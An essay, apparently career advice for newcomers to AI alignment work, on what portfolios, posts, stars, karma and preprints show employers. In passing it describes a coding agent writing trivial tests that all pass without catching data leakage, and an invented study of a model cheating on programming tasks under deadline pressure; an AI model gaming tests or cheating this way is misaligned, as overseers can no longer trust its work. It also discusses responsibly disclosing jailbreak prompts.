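Most managers who set a number wanted six to ten solved issues, which is months of work for many beginners. Managers also signed agreements to interview students who met their criteria, promising 101 interviews in total. Saha and colleagues don't know whether the managers kept those promises or whether anyone got a job. Saha and colleagues also run a programme that introduces students to open-source work, so they have some interest in showing that such work helps students. The signed agreements still make this better evidence than a survey in which managers can express approval without committing to anything.

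The managers' examples describe what happened in each contribution, and a count would miss most of it. A maintainer may accept a corrected spelling mistake in seconds. GitHub awards people the Pull Shark badge after projects accept their pull requests, but *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023) found almost no difference in the number of commits between developers with and without the badge. On a CV, a link to one difficult pull request and its discussion would be more useful than a total.

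Solo research projects and changes accepted into other people's projects demonstrate different abilities. A solo project can show that someone is able to choose a question and finish an experiment. An accepted change rarely shows this, because other people designed the project, but it can show that the candidate understands unfamiliar code and responds well to criticism. For a research engineer, a few substantial accepted changes might be more persuasive than another small experiment, but for a research scientist they would probably only supplement solo research.

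Some contributions to alignment tools show both research and engineering ability. For example, a newcomer might notice that a popular evaluation marks certain correct answers as wrong, measure how much this changes the published scores, and persuade the maintainers to fix it. But a maintainer's approval doesn't guarantee that the science is right, since maintainers mainly check whether a change works and suits the project. They also can't be sure who wrote it, because an agent can write the code and draft the replies to their comments.

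### What coding agents have changed

Almost everything on the list for a research repository used to be tedious, but a coding agent can now do most of it in minutes, including writing the readme, pinning the versions, tidying the scripts and adding 200 tests. Clean code and full documentation are therefore much weaker evidence about the author than they were. Polished cover letters have lost value as evidence for the same reason. Clean code and documentation are still worth having, because readers can use them and a repository that doesn't run now looks careless.

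The choice of experiment and the detection of errors show more about the author. An agent asked to "add tests" may write 200 that check only that every file loads and every function returns a number, and all of them could pass even if the training and test data overlap. Someone has to suspect the overlap to test for it. That could be a good agent, so the test no longer proves that the author thought of it. But the author still decides whether to look for problems in a result they like, and whether to report what they find.

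Candidates can show that they catch an AI agent's mistakes by keeping a short list of them in the repository. Each entry might describe what the agent got wrong, how the candidate noticed, and how the result changed after the correction. Candidates could also publish a record of their exchanges with the agent. The five senior engineers in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) reviewed records of this kind from junior engineers' debugging sessions, including which of the AI's suggestions each junior accepted or rejected. However, few employers will read a complete record of a month's work, and a candidate can choose flattering excerpts. Employers are more likely to read the short list, and an interviewer can ask about any entry.

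Experience appears to help people catch an agent's mistakes. The employers who told MATS Research that senior engineers get more from agents were giving their impressions, but some hiring data fit that view. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) examined firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. These firms hired about as many experienced software engineers as before, but the new hires were on average 1.28 years further past their bachelor's degree than earlier hires. AI assistants may help novices a great deal with single tasks in experiments, but the study suggests that in practice they may work best when experienced people use them.

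That study shows whom firms hired, which is only indirect evidence of who uses the tools well. Years since a degree are also a rough measure of skill and don't apply to programmers without one. The finding is still a warning for self-taught candidates, because an employer may assume that a newcomer accepted whatever the agent produced. Documenting corrections to the agent's output is one of the few ways to address that doubt before an interview.

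Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team allows candidates to use AI agents in all its engineering interviews, and in its 2026 call for applicants it expects most who choose not to use them to fail. The team still wants researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, but a candidate who builds a portfolio entirely by hand to prove they can code may be practising the wrong way for its interviews. Although the team's prediction is about interviews, it would be odd for the team to hold AI-assisted code in a repository against someone.

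Other employers disagree about whether candidates should be allowed to use AI in technical interviews. Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Four Years of GenAI*, surveyed 24 people in ten countries who hire or evaluate software engineers. Half allow it, mostly because the job involves using AI. Among those who don't, some want to see basic skills without help, and one argued that people who lack those skills can't build good software with AI either. Someone applying to several employers needs to be able to work with and without AI.

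The same survey suggests that employers are putting more weight on work they can watch. Fourteen of the 24 had changed how they judge candidates' software skills, most commonly by watching candidates use AI on realistic tasks, such as fixing a bug in existing code. Only 27% were very or extremely confident that their interviews could separate real skill from AI-assisted work. One employer said weak candidates were still easy to recognise, but strong candidates were hard to tell from those who only looked strong.

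Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask whether employers still open repositories, and direct evidence from 2026 is hard to find. One respondent tests people on the job and ignores portfolios. Some alignment employers welcome open-source work in their job advertisements and others don't mention it, so the advertisements don't settle the question. A candidate should therefore put a project's main result on the CV instead of relying on a link.

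A repository can also be useful in an interview. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) recommends that, for jobs involving AI, employers let candidates use it and assess how they check the output, fix bugs, and explain and modify what they have made. The candidate's own project would suit such an interview well. An interviewer could ask the candidate who built the probe project to rebalance the test data and predict, before running anything, how the 92% will change. Someone who understands the project should expect it to fall to about 77%, the balanced accuracy in the strong write-up. An agent could make the change in a minute, but the prediction would show whether the candidate knows what the 92% means.

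### What a research repository leaves out

A typical research repository contains a few thousand lines of code that one person wrote for one project. Much of the engineering at an AI company involves a codebase that hundreds of people change every week, where a careless edit can break someone else's experiment. The employers that MATS Research interviewed wanted people who could navigate large production codebases, quickly understand existing infrastructure, and coordinate with other teams. Solo projects give a candidate little chance to show these skills.

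The employers also wanted people who could write code to suit how long it has to last. A script that will run twice doesn't need the structure of a tool that a team will use for three years. An employer who sees only quick scripts can't tell whether the author could build a longer-lasting tool, and a small experiment wrapped in an elaborate framework might suggest poor judgement about where to spend time. A sentence in the readme can explain the choice, for example that the author kept the code simple because it supports a single paper.

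Some of the best evidence never becomes public, because engineers who have spent five years at a company usually can't publish the code they wrote there. Their GitHub pages may be nearly empty. Most of the recruiters Singer and colleagues interviewed seem to have understood this and didn't reject people for having nothing online, although one found it strange. Public code matters less for these engineers, who can point to a former employer and to colleagues who can vouch for them, than for someone with no other evidence of ability.

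A self-taught candidate can get some of the missing experience by contributing to a large open-source project, where they have to read other people's code, follow the project's conventions and wait for reviews. This won't teach them to share an expensive computing cluster or to change a system while a company's researchers are relying on it. Some employers suggested to MATS Research that fellowships should provide this practice by giving fellows access to shared clusters and large model codebases and having them contribute through pull requests.

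## Do more posts, stars and upvotes help?

A candidate who has posted one good project could spend the next month improving it, starting another, or writing ten short posts. The ten posts would make the portfolio look fuller and might get some upvotes. Whether they impress an employer depends on what the employer thinks they show.

Publishing a lot might show ability, steady productivity, or a wish to be seen. It is weak evidence of ability, because someone can write ten shallow posts in the time that one careful experiment takes, and AI tools have made shallow posts even quicker to write. It is better evidence of productivity if the work is spread over time. A post every month for two years is hard to fake afterwards on a forum that dates posts, and someone who kept it up alongside a job probably has some persistence. Thirty posts in the three weeks before an application deadline look more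 like a wish to be seen.

### What weaker items do to a strong set

Listing more pieces can make a candidate look weaker. Suppose a careful reader would rate one of a candidate's pieces 9 out of 10 and four others 5. Listing all five instead of only the best raises the total rating from 9 to 29 but lowers the average from 9 to 5.8. A reader who opens one link at random then has a one in five chance of seeing the best piece, instead of being certain to see it.

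In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) argue that people who judge a set of items tend to average the items' values, while people who put the set together expect the values to be added. In their first four studies, some participants chose what to offer and others judged a single version of the offer.

| Offer, with the weaker item in brackets | Judged without it | Judged with it | Presenters who included it |
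|---|---|---|---|
| iPod and cover (one free song) | $242 | $177 | 11 of 12 |
| Hotel with a five-star pool (three-star restaurant) | $109 a night | $92 a night | 54 of 75 |
| $750 fine for littering (two hours of community service) | Severity 5.8 out of 7 | 5.2 | 25 of 29 |
| $1,750 scholarship (another $15 for textbooks) | Generosity 4.3 out of 7 | 3.3 | 32 of 50 |

Weaver and colleagues think presenters consider the items one at a time and include anything better than nothing, whereas judges form one impression of the whole. In their last study, the one closest to a portfolio, participants imagined applying to direct a film after making a five-star film and a three-star film. Those who first rated the five-star film alone expected the three-star film to help, while those who first rated both together expected it to hurt. No employers took part, so the study measured only what participants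 predicted. The preprint also reports one average as 7.06 on a scale that ends at 7, so its exact figures need some caution.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *Testing Presenter's Paradox*, from the commercial marketing institute ConversionXL, describes a repeat of the iPod study with 596 people, compared with about 40 judges in the original. Participants in the repeat valued the iPod at $183 alone and $172 with the song, a difference that could easily be chance. Results for six other products were mostly weak effects in the same direction, but people valued a camera about $50 more when it came with a spare battery.

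*The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* (Krüger, Mata and Ihmels, 2014) points out that presenters in the original study compared two offers side by side, while judges saw only one. In its three experiments, people in both roles preferred the larger offer when they saw both, and were largely indifferent when they saw only one. If that is right, adding weaker items to a portfolio might not hurt it, but wouldn't help much either.

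A related effect, described by the psychologist Christopher Hsee in 1998, has firmer support. People who see only one option sometimes value a smaller offering more than others value a larger one. For example, people shown a set of intact dishes would pay more than people shown a larger set with more intact dishes and some broken ones. Another team repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people and found the effect in all three, though in one it was less than half its original size, according to SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the abstract of a psychology conference talk.

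The best evidence about candidates comes from a test of academic CVs. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Knetsch (2017), in *Impact of Lower Rated Journals on Economists' Judgments of Publication Lists*, asked economists to rate invented publication lists from 1 to 10, and 378 people from 44 universities replied. A list of eight papers in strong journals scored 8.1 on average, but 7.6 when it also had six papers in lesser journals. Another list of eight, which included some slightly less prestigious journals, scored 7.0 alone and 6.3 with papers in lesser journals added. The penalty disappeared when the same person saw the short and long lists together. The first pair then scored about the same, and in the second pair the longer list scored higher, 6.9 to 6.5.

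The economists didn't simply average, however. A list made up only of lower-ranked journals scored 3.2. If they had given every paper equal weight, the first long list should have scored roughly

(8 × 8.1 + 6 × 3.2) / 14 = 6.0

and they gave it 7.6. In the invented portfolio, then, 5.8 probably exaggerates the damage, and listing the four weaker pieces might cost the candidate a few tenths of a point. Only about 16% of the people invited took part, and they judged journal names, which a forum post doesn't have. Powdthavee and colleagues also point out that selectors mostly judge people one at a time when they decide whom to shortlist, so the separate ratings are the more relevant ones. None of these experiments tested language models, which score applications in the early stages at MATS.

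A weak item might also count against a candidate because readers know the candidate is trying to persuade them. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) explain why weakly favourable arguments can backfire by modelling listeners who allow for a speaker's hidden agenda. A reader who expects candidates to lead with their best work will infer from a mediocre first link that the rest is no better. Candidates can avoid most of this problem by putting their strongest piece first.

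### The case for posting often

Neel Nanda, whose application task sets a high standard for evidence, once published a blog post every day for a month to cure his perfectionism. The posts were mostly life advice, not research. In *About Me*, he describes them as rough first drafts that are "deliberately not quality controlled".

Nanda reports in *Mini Blog Post 27* that he wrote about 67,000 words in a month of blogging, at seven times the speed of his one earlier post, and that readers liked the results at least as much. The earlier post had taken about 20 hours for 5,000 words, with feedback from around ten people. He concluded that he had wasted a lot of effort fixing flaws that didn't matter to anyone else. The project also grew from a planned 15 minutes a day to two or three hours, which someone with a full-time job might not manage.

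Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that the challenge helped him produce much of the public work that helped build the field of interpretability. It also led to him meeting his partner. He describes this as increasing his "luck surface area", meaning the number of ways a good opportunity could reach him. Another example is an unedited three-hour video in which he reads and comments on a well-known interpretability paper. The video has about 30,000 views.

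The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, goes further in his summary and credits the daily posts themselves with helping to start the field. Nanda's own account is more modest and more plausible, since posts about friendship and motivation can't have taught anyone much about neural networks. The month seems to have given him a habit of publishing, which he then applied to research. A reader points out below the summary that Nanda has two gold medals and one bronze from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone with that record might have done well without the blog, and we rarely hear from people who wrote every day for a month and got nothing from it.

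A few people who posted daily have written about the results. *November Retrospective* covers a month of posting at least 500 words a day while working, and calls most of the results "pretty mediocre". According to *Reflections on Inkhaven*, another daily writer hoped to set down most of their core thinking on AI risk and managed perhaps 10 to 20% of it, but found that writing exposed their confusions. Sivers, in *Writing daily, but posting when ready*, thinks a month of daily posts made his writing worse because he had no time to doubt his first conclusion. He still writes for hours every day but publishes only what he thinks is worth a reader's time.

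The argument for volume also holds for people who post less often than daily. Suppose one in 20 of a newcomer's posts is excellent, for reasons the author can't predict. With three posts, the chance of at least one excellent post is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With 30 posts it is 79%, even if the author never improves, and practice should raise the odds further. An employer who knows about the other 29 should be a little less impressed by the excellent one, because a more able author would have needed fewer attempts. But the author still wrote it, and might not have written an excellent post without the other attempts.

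### Posting many and listing few

Nanda's advice on what to write is compatible with the experiments on weaker items, which concern what someone shows a judge. A candidate can post fairly freely and still be strict about what goes on the CV. Nanda does something similar by promoting the posts he likes best and letting the mediocre ones be forgotten. His website has a page of top posts for new readers. Upvotes help with the sorting, because forums show popular posts to many more people.

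In the invented portfolio, the candidate would link to the piece rated 9 and leave the other four on the forum. If they later write something that deserves an 8, they can add it, which would make the average 8.5. To show steady effort without asking the employer to read every post, they could add one line such as "14 other posts since March 2025" with a link to their profile.

Nanda's advice on emailing researchers supports a short list too. He assumes a busy reader may stop at any point, so he wants the most impressive facts first. He is more interested in a substantial contribution to a useful open-source library, or to a particular paper, than in membership of a well-known group.

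The separation isn't complete, because an interested employer may search for the candidate's name and find everything. A rough post labelled as rough probably does little damage, but a confident post with a serious mistake can do more. Candidates who mainly want practice can also write privately and get much of the benefit without the exposure.

### GitHub stars

Candidates sometimes quote numbers, such as a repository's star count, instead of listing their work. GitHub users can star a repository with one click, either to show appreciation or to bookmark it, so the star count measures attention and is only moderately related to how much people use the code.

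Merchants also sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Some users swap them, and some companies have offered gifts in return for them. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) list résumé fraud among the reported motives for faking stars, alongside impressing investors and spreading malware.

Researchers built a tool called StarScout to find suspected fake stars and ran it on records of public GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. It flags accounts that star one repository, do at most one other thing there on the same day, and then show no further activity. It also flags groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within a 30-day period. Fake accounts sometimes star popular projects as cover, so the researchers then kept only repositories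 where suspected fake stars numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of all stars in a single month, and also made up more than 10% of the repository's stars overall.

StarScout flagged about 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had probably run a campaign to get them. At the peak in July 2024, such repositories made up almost 17% of all those that received at least 50 stars that month. Nobody can confirm from public data that a particular star is fake, but GitHub or the owners had deleted 90% of the flagged repositories by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample.

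Most of the deleted repositories appear to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Among the surviving repositories the team examined, AI was the largest category after spam, and many of the AI repositories held the code for academic papers. Buying stars attracted real attention for less than two months and became a liability after that.

An alignment employer has little reason to worry about malware, but the study also shows that stars are easy to fake. StarScout ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, so it would miss a candidate who got 30 from friends. Genuine stars can mislead too, because a handy list of links may collect more of them than a difficult experiment that few people can follow. In the study, fake accounts rarely opened issues, submitted pull requests or wrote comments, which take more work to fake. A bug report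 from a researcher who tried to use the candidate's code is therefore better evidence than another hundred stars, and the candidate can link to it.

### Papers and citations

An author can publish more papers by splitting one project into three preprints or by contributing a little to several large teams. AI tools have made both easier, and arXiv's limit of two new papers a month still allows 24 a year. The economists' ratings suggest that the extra papers might even lower a reader's opinion of the author. Powdthavee and colleagues worry that useful but modest work, such as replications, may go unpublished if authors expect it to count against them. A self-taught candidate with no publications doesn't face the same risk as an economist with eight strong ones, because the candidate has no better papers for a modest first one to detract from.

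Citations are harder to inflate because other authors have to supply most of them, but they arrive slowly. A newcomer who posted a preprint four months before applying may have none, however good the paper is. Authors can also cite themselves. Someone who posts *n* papers, each citing all the earlier ones, collects

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

citations without anyone else having read them, which is 45 for ten papers. Other people's citations vary in meaning too, since a paper may appear in a list of 12 related works or be the method on which someone built a whole study. If a candidate has only a few citations, it would be more informative to name the one that matters, for example by saying that another group used their dataset.

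### Forum karma

A LessWrong post's karma is the total of readers' votes. Readers can vote strongly or weakly, and established users' votes count for more. The site uses karma to promote good posts and hide bad ones, but *Improving on the Karma System*, a post on the site, calls it a popularity contest.

Posts on broad subjects get more upvotes. A commenter on *Forum karma overrates some posts*, a discussion on the similar Effective Altruism Forum, explains that karma measures appeal to the whole audience, so posts that only some readers can follow score lower. Suppose 10,000 people see the front page and 200 of them understand interpretability. A technical post that half of those specialists upvote gets 100 votes, while a post about a community argument gets 300 if 3% of all readers upvote it. One LessWrong user has the impression that a catchy title, a current controversy and agreement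 with the site's usual opinions raise karma, while a thorough literature review lowers it.

When LessWrong users voted again on a shortlist of posts from 2018, long after the posts had appeared, the correlation between a post's original karma and its new score was about 0.36, or 0.43 without one outlier. Karma therefore accounted for 13 to 18% of the variation in the new scores. Among posts above roughly 150 karma, the relationship was hard to see. The comparison could understate karma's value because the shortlist had already excluded most poor posts, or overstate it because the same community voted both times and had more often read the popular posts. Neither vote measured whether the author would be good at alignment research.

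A former MATS fellow from the fourth and eighth cohorts has suggested that selection needs something like LessWrong karma but harder to game. The fellow thought MATS relied too much on academic record, coding and machine-learning experience, and missed people who think seriously about the risks of AI and start their own projects. Karma might help identify some of these people, since it partly rewards engagement with the forum's concerns. But if a fellowship place depended on karma, applicants would write for votes, ask friends for them, or create extra accounts to upvote themselves.

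*Eigenkarma trust at scale* describes a prototype that might resist this better, in which each reader decides whose upvotes to see. An employer could then count only the votes of researchers it respects, so a hundred new accounts would add nothing to the score. The score would be much like a very brief reference. It would also share a reference's main drawback for outsiders, since a newcomer whose work none of those researchers had read would score zero.

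## Can posting weak or overclaimed work hurt a candidate?

A newcomer whose posts nobody reads loses only time. A post can do more harm if a researcher whose opinion matters to their job search reads it and thinks badly of it. How much harm depends on what went wrong, because employers draw different conclusions from a small result, an honest mistake, an exaggerated finding and AI output that nobody checked.

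### What an employer can infer

In an invented example, an author tests whether a language model cheats more at programming tasks when the prompt mentions a deadline. The author gives one model 100 tasks with a deadline and 100 without. It cheats on 30 of the tasks with a deadline and 20 of those without. The difference is 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 12, so it could be due to chance.

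One author reports this and adds that settling the question would take about 300 tasks of each kind. An employer learns that this person can run a comparison and knows how far to trust it. The result is too small to reveal much about their research taste, but it is unlikely to count against them.

A second author reports the same numbers without knowing that the scoring script wrongly counts programs that run out of time as cheats. Eight of the 30 apparent cheats are really timeouts, so the true comparison is 22 against 20. All researchers make mistakes, and Nanda tells beginners to assume by default that their results are false. An employer would mainly want to know how easy the mistake was to catch. If the author had read ten of the 30 flagged attempts at random, they would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one timeout, so missing the bug suggests that they never looked at their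 data. A mistake that only a specialist could find would count against them much less.

A third author reports correct numbers under the title "Time pressure makes AI models cheat 50% more often". It's true that 30 is 50% more than 20, but the author tested one model and the effect may not exist. Nanda says he often thinks poorly of someone who "pretends their results are better than they are". Either the author didn't notice that the title claims more than the evidence supports, or they noticed and hoped the reader wouldn't. In both cases, a supervisor with little time would have to recheck everything this person reported.

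Overclaiming can also hurt a candidate in an interview. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, Hobbhahn describes "soft lies", such as overstating an ability or leaving out an important clarification. He thinks a skilled interviewer will usually catch them, and that an employer would find out anyway once the candidate started work.

The fourth author asked an agent to run the study and write it up, and posted the result without reading it closely. One of its references doesn't exist. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote in May 2026 that clear evidence of unchecked AI output means arXiv can't trust anything in the paper. That reasoning is sound even for a single bad reference. Suppose 80% of authors check their work carefully, and that an invented reference gets into 1% of their papers and 30% of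 everyone else's. Out of 1,000 papers, 8 by careful authors and 60 by careless ones would contain an invented reference, so the chance that such a paper came from a careful author is 8 / 68, or 12%. Looking up a reference takes a minute, so a reader will assume that an author who didn't do it also skipped the checks that take a day.

### How beginners come to overclaim

Most overclaiming probably doesn't start as dishonesty. Nanda has noticed that new researchers often become confident in their ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones. He also sees them seize on any positive result because they think only positive results are worth sharing. The table lists five common forms of overclaiming.

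| Overclaim | How it arises | In the deadline project |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from one model or one random seed | More runs cost time and money, and the first already looks like an answer | The title refers to "AI models", but the author tested one |
| Leaving out a baseline | The author knows their own idea well and has hardly thought about duller ones | Any extra sentence in the prompt might increase cheating |
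| Choosing the best of many runs | The author keeps adjusting until something works, and by then the earlier attempts feel like practice | The deadline wording was the ninth of twelve |
| Reading intention into a model's output | Models write in the first person, so their text resembles a confession | The model writes "I'm running out of time", and the author reports that it panicked |
| Presenting known work as new | Earlier papers use other terms, and the author searches only after finishing | Someone has already measured the effect under another name |

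Even if the model cheats on 20% of tasks whatever the wording, there is a roughly 40% chance that trying twelve wordings will produce a gap of 10 points or more by luck.

Adding a few models helps less than one might hope. Suppose an effect appears in all *n* models that an author tests, and let *f* be the share of all models in which it would fail to appear. The largest *f* that the result leaves reasonably possible, at the usual 5% level, satisfies

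(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives 95% for one model, 63% for three and 26% for ten. This assumes that the author picked the models at random. In practice people pick whatever is free and easy to run, often several sizes from the same company, so the real uncertainty is greater. None of this makes a study of one model worthless. The author only has to name the model in the title.

Inferring a model's intentions from its output requires extra care in alignment because researchers there study deception and hidden goals. A model that writes about running out of time may be repeating what the prompt told it. The author could add a deadline unrelated to the task, such as the office closing at five, and see whether the cheating changes. Even if it doesn't, the author has shown only that the model cheated more when the prompt mentioned its deadline, and "panicked" is a theory about why.

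### What LessWrong keeps out

Some weak work never reaches an employer because a moderator stops it. LessWrong's moderators used to have to either let poor first posts through for readers to vote down or block them out of sight. In 2023 they began rejecting more of these posts but displaying them on a public page, usually with an explanation (*[New] Rejected Content Section*). The standard reasons included AI posts that covered only the basics, arguments that ignored earlier discussion, openings that didn't make the main point clear, and conclusions that didn't follow. The moderators also expected authors to express uncertainty, with numbers where possible.

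A rejection is therefore public, and an employer could find it, but only by looking for it. The moderators argued that newcomers should worry less under this system than before, because the worst likely outcome was now a note from one moderator rather than downvotes from many readers. They suggested keeping a first post short, so that nobody writes thousands of words before hearing about a basic problem.

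AI-written submissions led to stricter rules. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, in force by March 2025, barred first-time writers from including any AI text. Established users could use AI help if they added significant value, vouched for everything, and avoided the usual AI style. As a rough guide, they were expected to spend at least one minute per 50 words. The moderators later admitted that the style condition had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

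In March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced the earlier policy. Text now counts as AI output if a model wrote it, even if a person then revised it, or if a model substantially rewrote a person's draft. Authors must put such text in a labelled block that names the model. Software scores each post for AI writing and automatically rejects those above a threshold, now including posts by established users. At the time, the moderators were also lowering that threshold. Newcomers can use labelled blocks, but a first post made up mostly of them is unlikely to be accepted.

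The rules don't cover code, or facts and arguments that an author found with AI and then put in their own words. A candidate can have an AI agent run every experiment and still follow the rules by writing the write-up themselves.

The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. They imagine a reader asking why the author is so confident of a claim, and the author replying that they didn't write that sentence and aren't that confident after rereading it. An interviewer could ask a candidate the same question, with more at stake.

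Nanda objected to the new rules in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. He read the policy as one that would have required him to label several widely read posts as AI output, and said he would have either broken the rule or posted elsewhere. The moderators replied that cleaning up dictation was a different case, and that his posts had scored zero on their detector. When he suggested letting authors declare that they stood behind a piece, one moderator said he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, because he had seen many authors get it wrong, including some with high karma.

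That reply matters for anyone who thinks they have checked an AI draft. Swapped words and added qualifiers can change what a sentence means, and they are easy to miss when tired. Similarly, when the Effective Altruism Forum asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves, some low-effort posts opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. Since July 2026 the forum has labelled posts automatically, based on a detector's score. A general assurance in a portfolio probably does little to persuade an employer for the same reason, and a specific one, such as "I read all 50 flagged attempts and rescored eight", is more useful.

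### What arXiv keeps out

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since late 2025. The first change, which it announced on 31 October of that year in *Attention Authors* (2025), was the rule that computer science reviews must pass peer review first. It covers position papers too. Moderators had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to 404 Media. For alignment, the rule on position papers may matter more, because a conceptual argument about how companies should train or test their models could fall under it. The author of such a piece will usually have to start on a forum. arXiv may also decline course projects and research proposals, which are what many beginners have to offer.

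The stricter endorsement rule of 21 January 2026, which mainly affects newcomers, was a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

arXiv then introduced penalties, and authors who submit unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Suspended authors can apply for reinstatement after the year. In a number of cases arXiv will then ask for work that has already passed peer review, and it typically lifts all restrictions after three such papers. A year is a long time for a candidate to be unable to post on arXiv, given that MATS selects fellows three times a year. arXiv also holds co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed, so a newcomer has good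 reason to read the whole paper before putting their name on it.

It is less clear how often arXiv will catch anyone. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* quotes Abalkina, who studies the trade in ready-made papers, as saying that there are plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them. The article also mentions a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in posted papers.

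The monthly limit followed in October. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support requests. Authors may have three submissions in progress at once, and rejected papers count toward the limit of two a month, as Avasthi (2026) points out. She objects that the limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteers have to moderate, when researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days. Few newcomers will have a third sound paper to post in a month, so the limit should rarely hold back a good candidate.

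arXiv's cap on submissions per author hasn't reduced the total so far. The server received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A per-person cap can't do much about growth that comes from more people submitting.

Figures on rejections are scarce. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of papers held back for review, many of which arXiv eventually rejects, has risen even faster than the rejection rate, but the article gives no percentages. The clearest figure comes from engrXiv (2025), a smaller server for engineering papers, which declined roughly half of its submissions after an influx of papers that looked plausible at a glance but proved unsound on inspection.

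These filters work best against the fourth author in the deadline example, because it is easy to prove that the reference was invented. They would probably let the third author through. A post titled "Time pressure makes AI models cheat 50% more often" could contain real data, real references and the author's own prose, and a moderator with a few minutes to review it would have no reason to reject it. The first person to object may then be a researcher who is considering hiring the author.

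### Correcting a claim in public

Some well-known people in AI safety have revised their public claims without obvious harm, though authors who find a mistake after posting often fear that admitting it will make things worse. Hobbhahn's post on the job market originally told applicants that if an employer rejected them before the interview stage, they clearly weren't ready and should build skills for another six months or so. After Nanda commented that CV screening can be noisy, Hobbhahn changed the line to "You might not be there yet" and credited Nanda's point in the text. The change improved the advice and lets readers see that Hobbhahn listens to criticism.

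Nanda has reversed a larger judgement of his own. Many researchers, including Nanda, once hoped that sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, would transform the field. In his 2025 guide for newcomers, he called the stream of small improvements to them a fad, a word he expected some people to dispute. He said that he had worked on some of the papers himself, and he concluded that the tool had not been the breakthrough he had hoped for. He also wrote that completely reverse-engineering a model, an aim that used to excite him, now looked "basically doomed". Several readers thanked him for the guide and asked how to get started.

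Neither man was withdrawing an experimental result, and both already had reputations. A newcomer who retracts their only finding may not be received as well. But a newcomer also has less reputation to lose, and an employer who finds the correction next to the error learns something about the candidate that a flawless post wouldn't show.

A correction is more useful if it explains the error as well as fixing it. When 404 Media first covered arXiv's rule on review articles, its story gave the impression that arXiv had stopped accepting any computer science papers still under peer review. The outlet changed the story and subtitle and added a note explaining the mistake. The second author in the deadline example could do the same, with a note at the top explaining that the script had counted eight timeouts as cheating, that the true figures are 22 and 20, and that the study no longer gives any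 reason to think deadlines matter. The title would also need to change, because many people will read only that.

A forum post is easier to correct than a preprint. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to post it. Authors can add a corrected version, but the original stays on the permanent record. It makes sense for a candidate who is unsure of a result to post it on a forum first, and to submit it to arXiv only after a few people have looked for errors.

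### Dangerous and confidential material

Some posts do damage that no correction can undo. A candidate who finds a prompt that gets a widely used model to give dangerous instructions can show skill by describing the type of weakness and how often the prompt works. Publishing the prompt itself adds little evidence of skill and helps people who want to misuse it. Researchers usually tell the developer first, allow time for a fix, and leave out details that readers don't need to assess the work. An alignment employer would have good reason to worry about a candidate who skipped these steps, since its own staff handle similar material.

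A work test, early access to an unreleased model, or a collaborator's unpublished data may come with a confidentiality agreement, and a candidate who breaks one gives the next employer reason to expect the same. Sigurðsson says arXiv has had several cases of people submitting a manuscript without the approval of their large research team. arXiv then leaves the main sanction to the team, but it examines the person's later submissions closely and may also suspend the person. Anyone unsure whether they may post something can ask the other party in writing.

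### Is it riskier not to post?

Many people who advise newcomers would say this worry is misplaced, because most posts by unknown authors go unnoticed, the author can improve them later, and the people who hold back for fear of embarrassment are often careful ones whose work would have been fine. LessWrong's moderators told nervous newcomers to look at what the site rejects, and added, "If you're worried, likely you're not" in the group whose posts are rejected. Employers also have no public work to find if a candidate posts nothing.

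There is something odd about the first part of this argument, though. If nobody reads a post, it can't impress anyone either. The expected benefit of posting is roughly

*L* + *r*(*gG* − *hH*)

where *L* is what the author gains even if no employer sees the piece, such as practice and comments, and *r* is the chance that an employer reads it. An employer who does read it has a chance *g* of being impressed, which is worth *G* to the candidate, and a chance *h* of being put off, which costs *H*. A small *r* shrinks the gain and the loss together.

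Suppose *L* is 2 points, *G* is 20, *H* is 30, and *g* and *h* are both 20%. When an employer reads the post, the candidate then loses 2 points on average. If employers read only 5% of posts, posting is still worth 1.9 points on average, close to the full value of *L*. If the candidate puts a link at the top of their CV and the employer is certain to read it, the benefit falls to zero. So the reassuring advice holds for practice posts written months before an application, but is much less safe for the piece a candidate chooses to present.

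Whether a post improves also depends on its readers. If nobody reads the second author's post, nobody will find the timeouts, and the mistake will still be there when an employer follows the link a year later.

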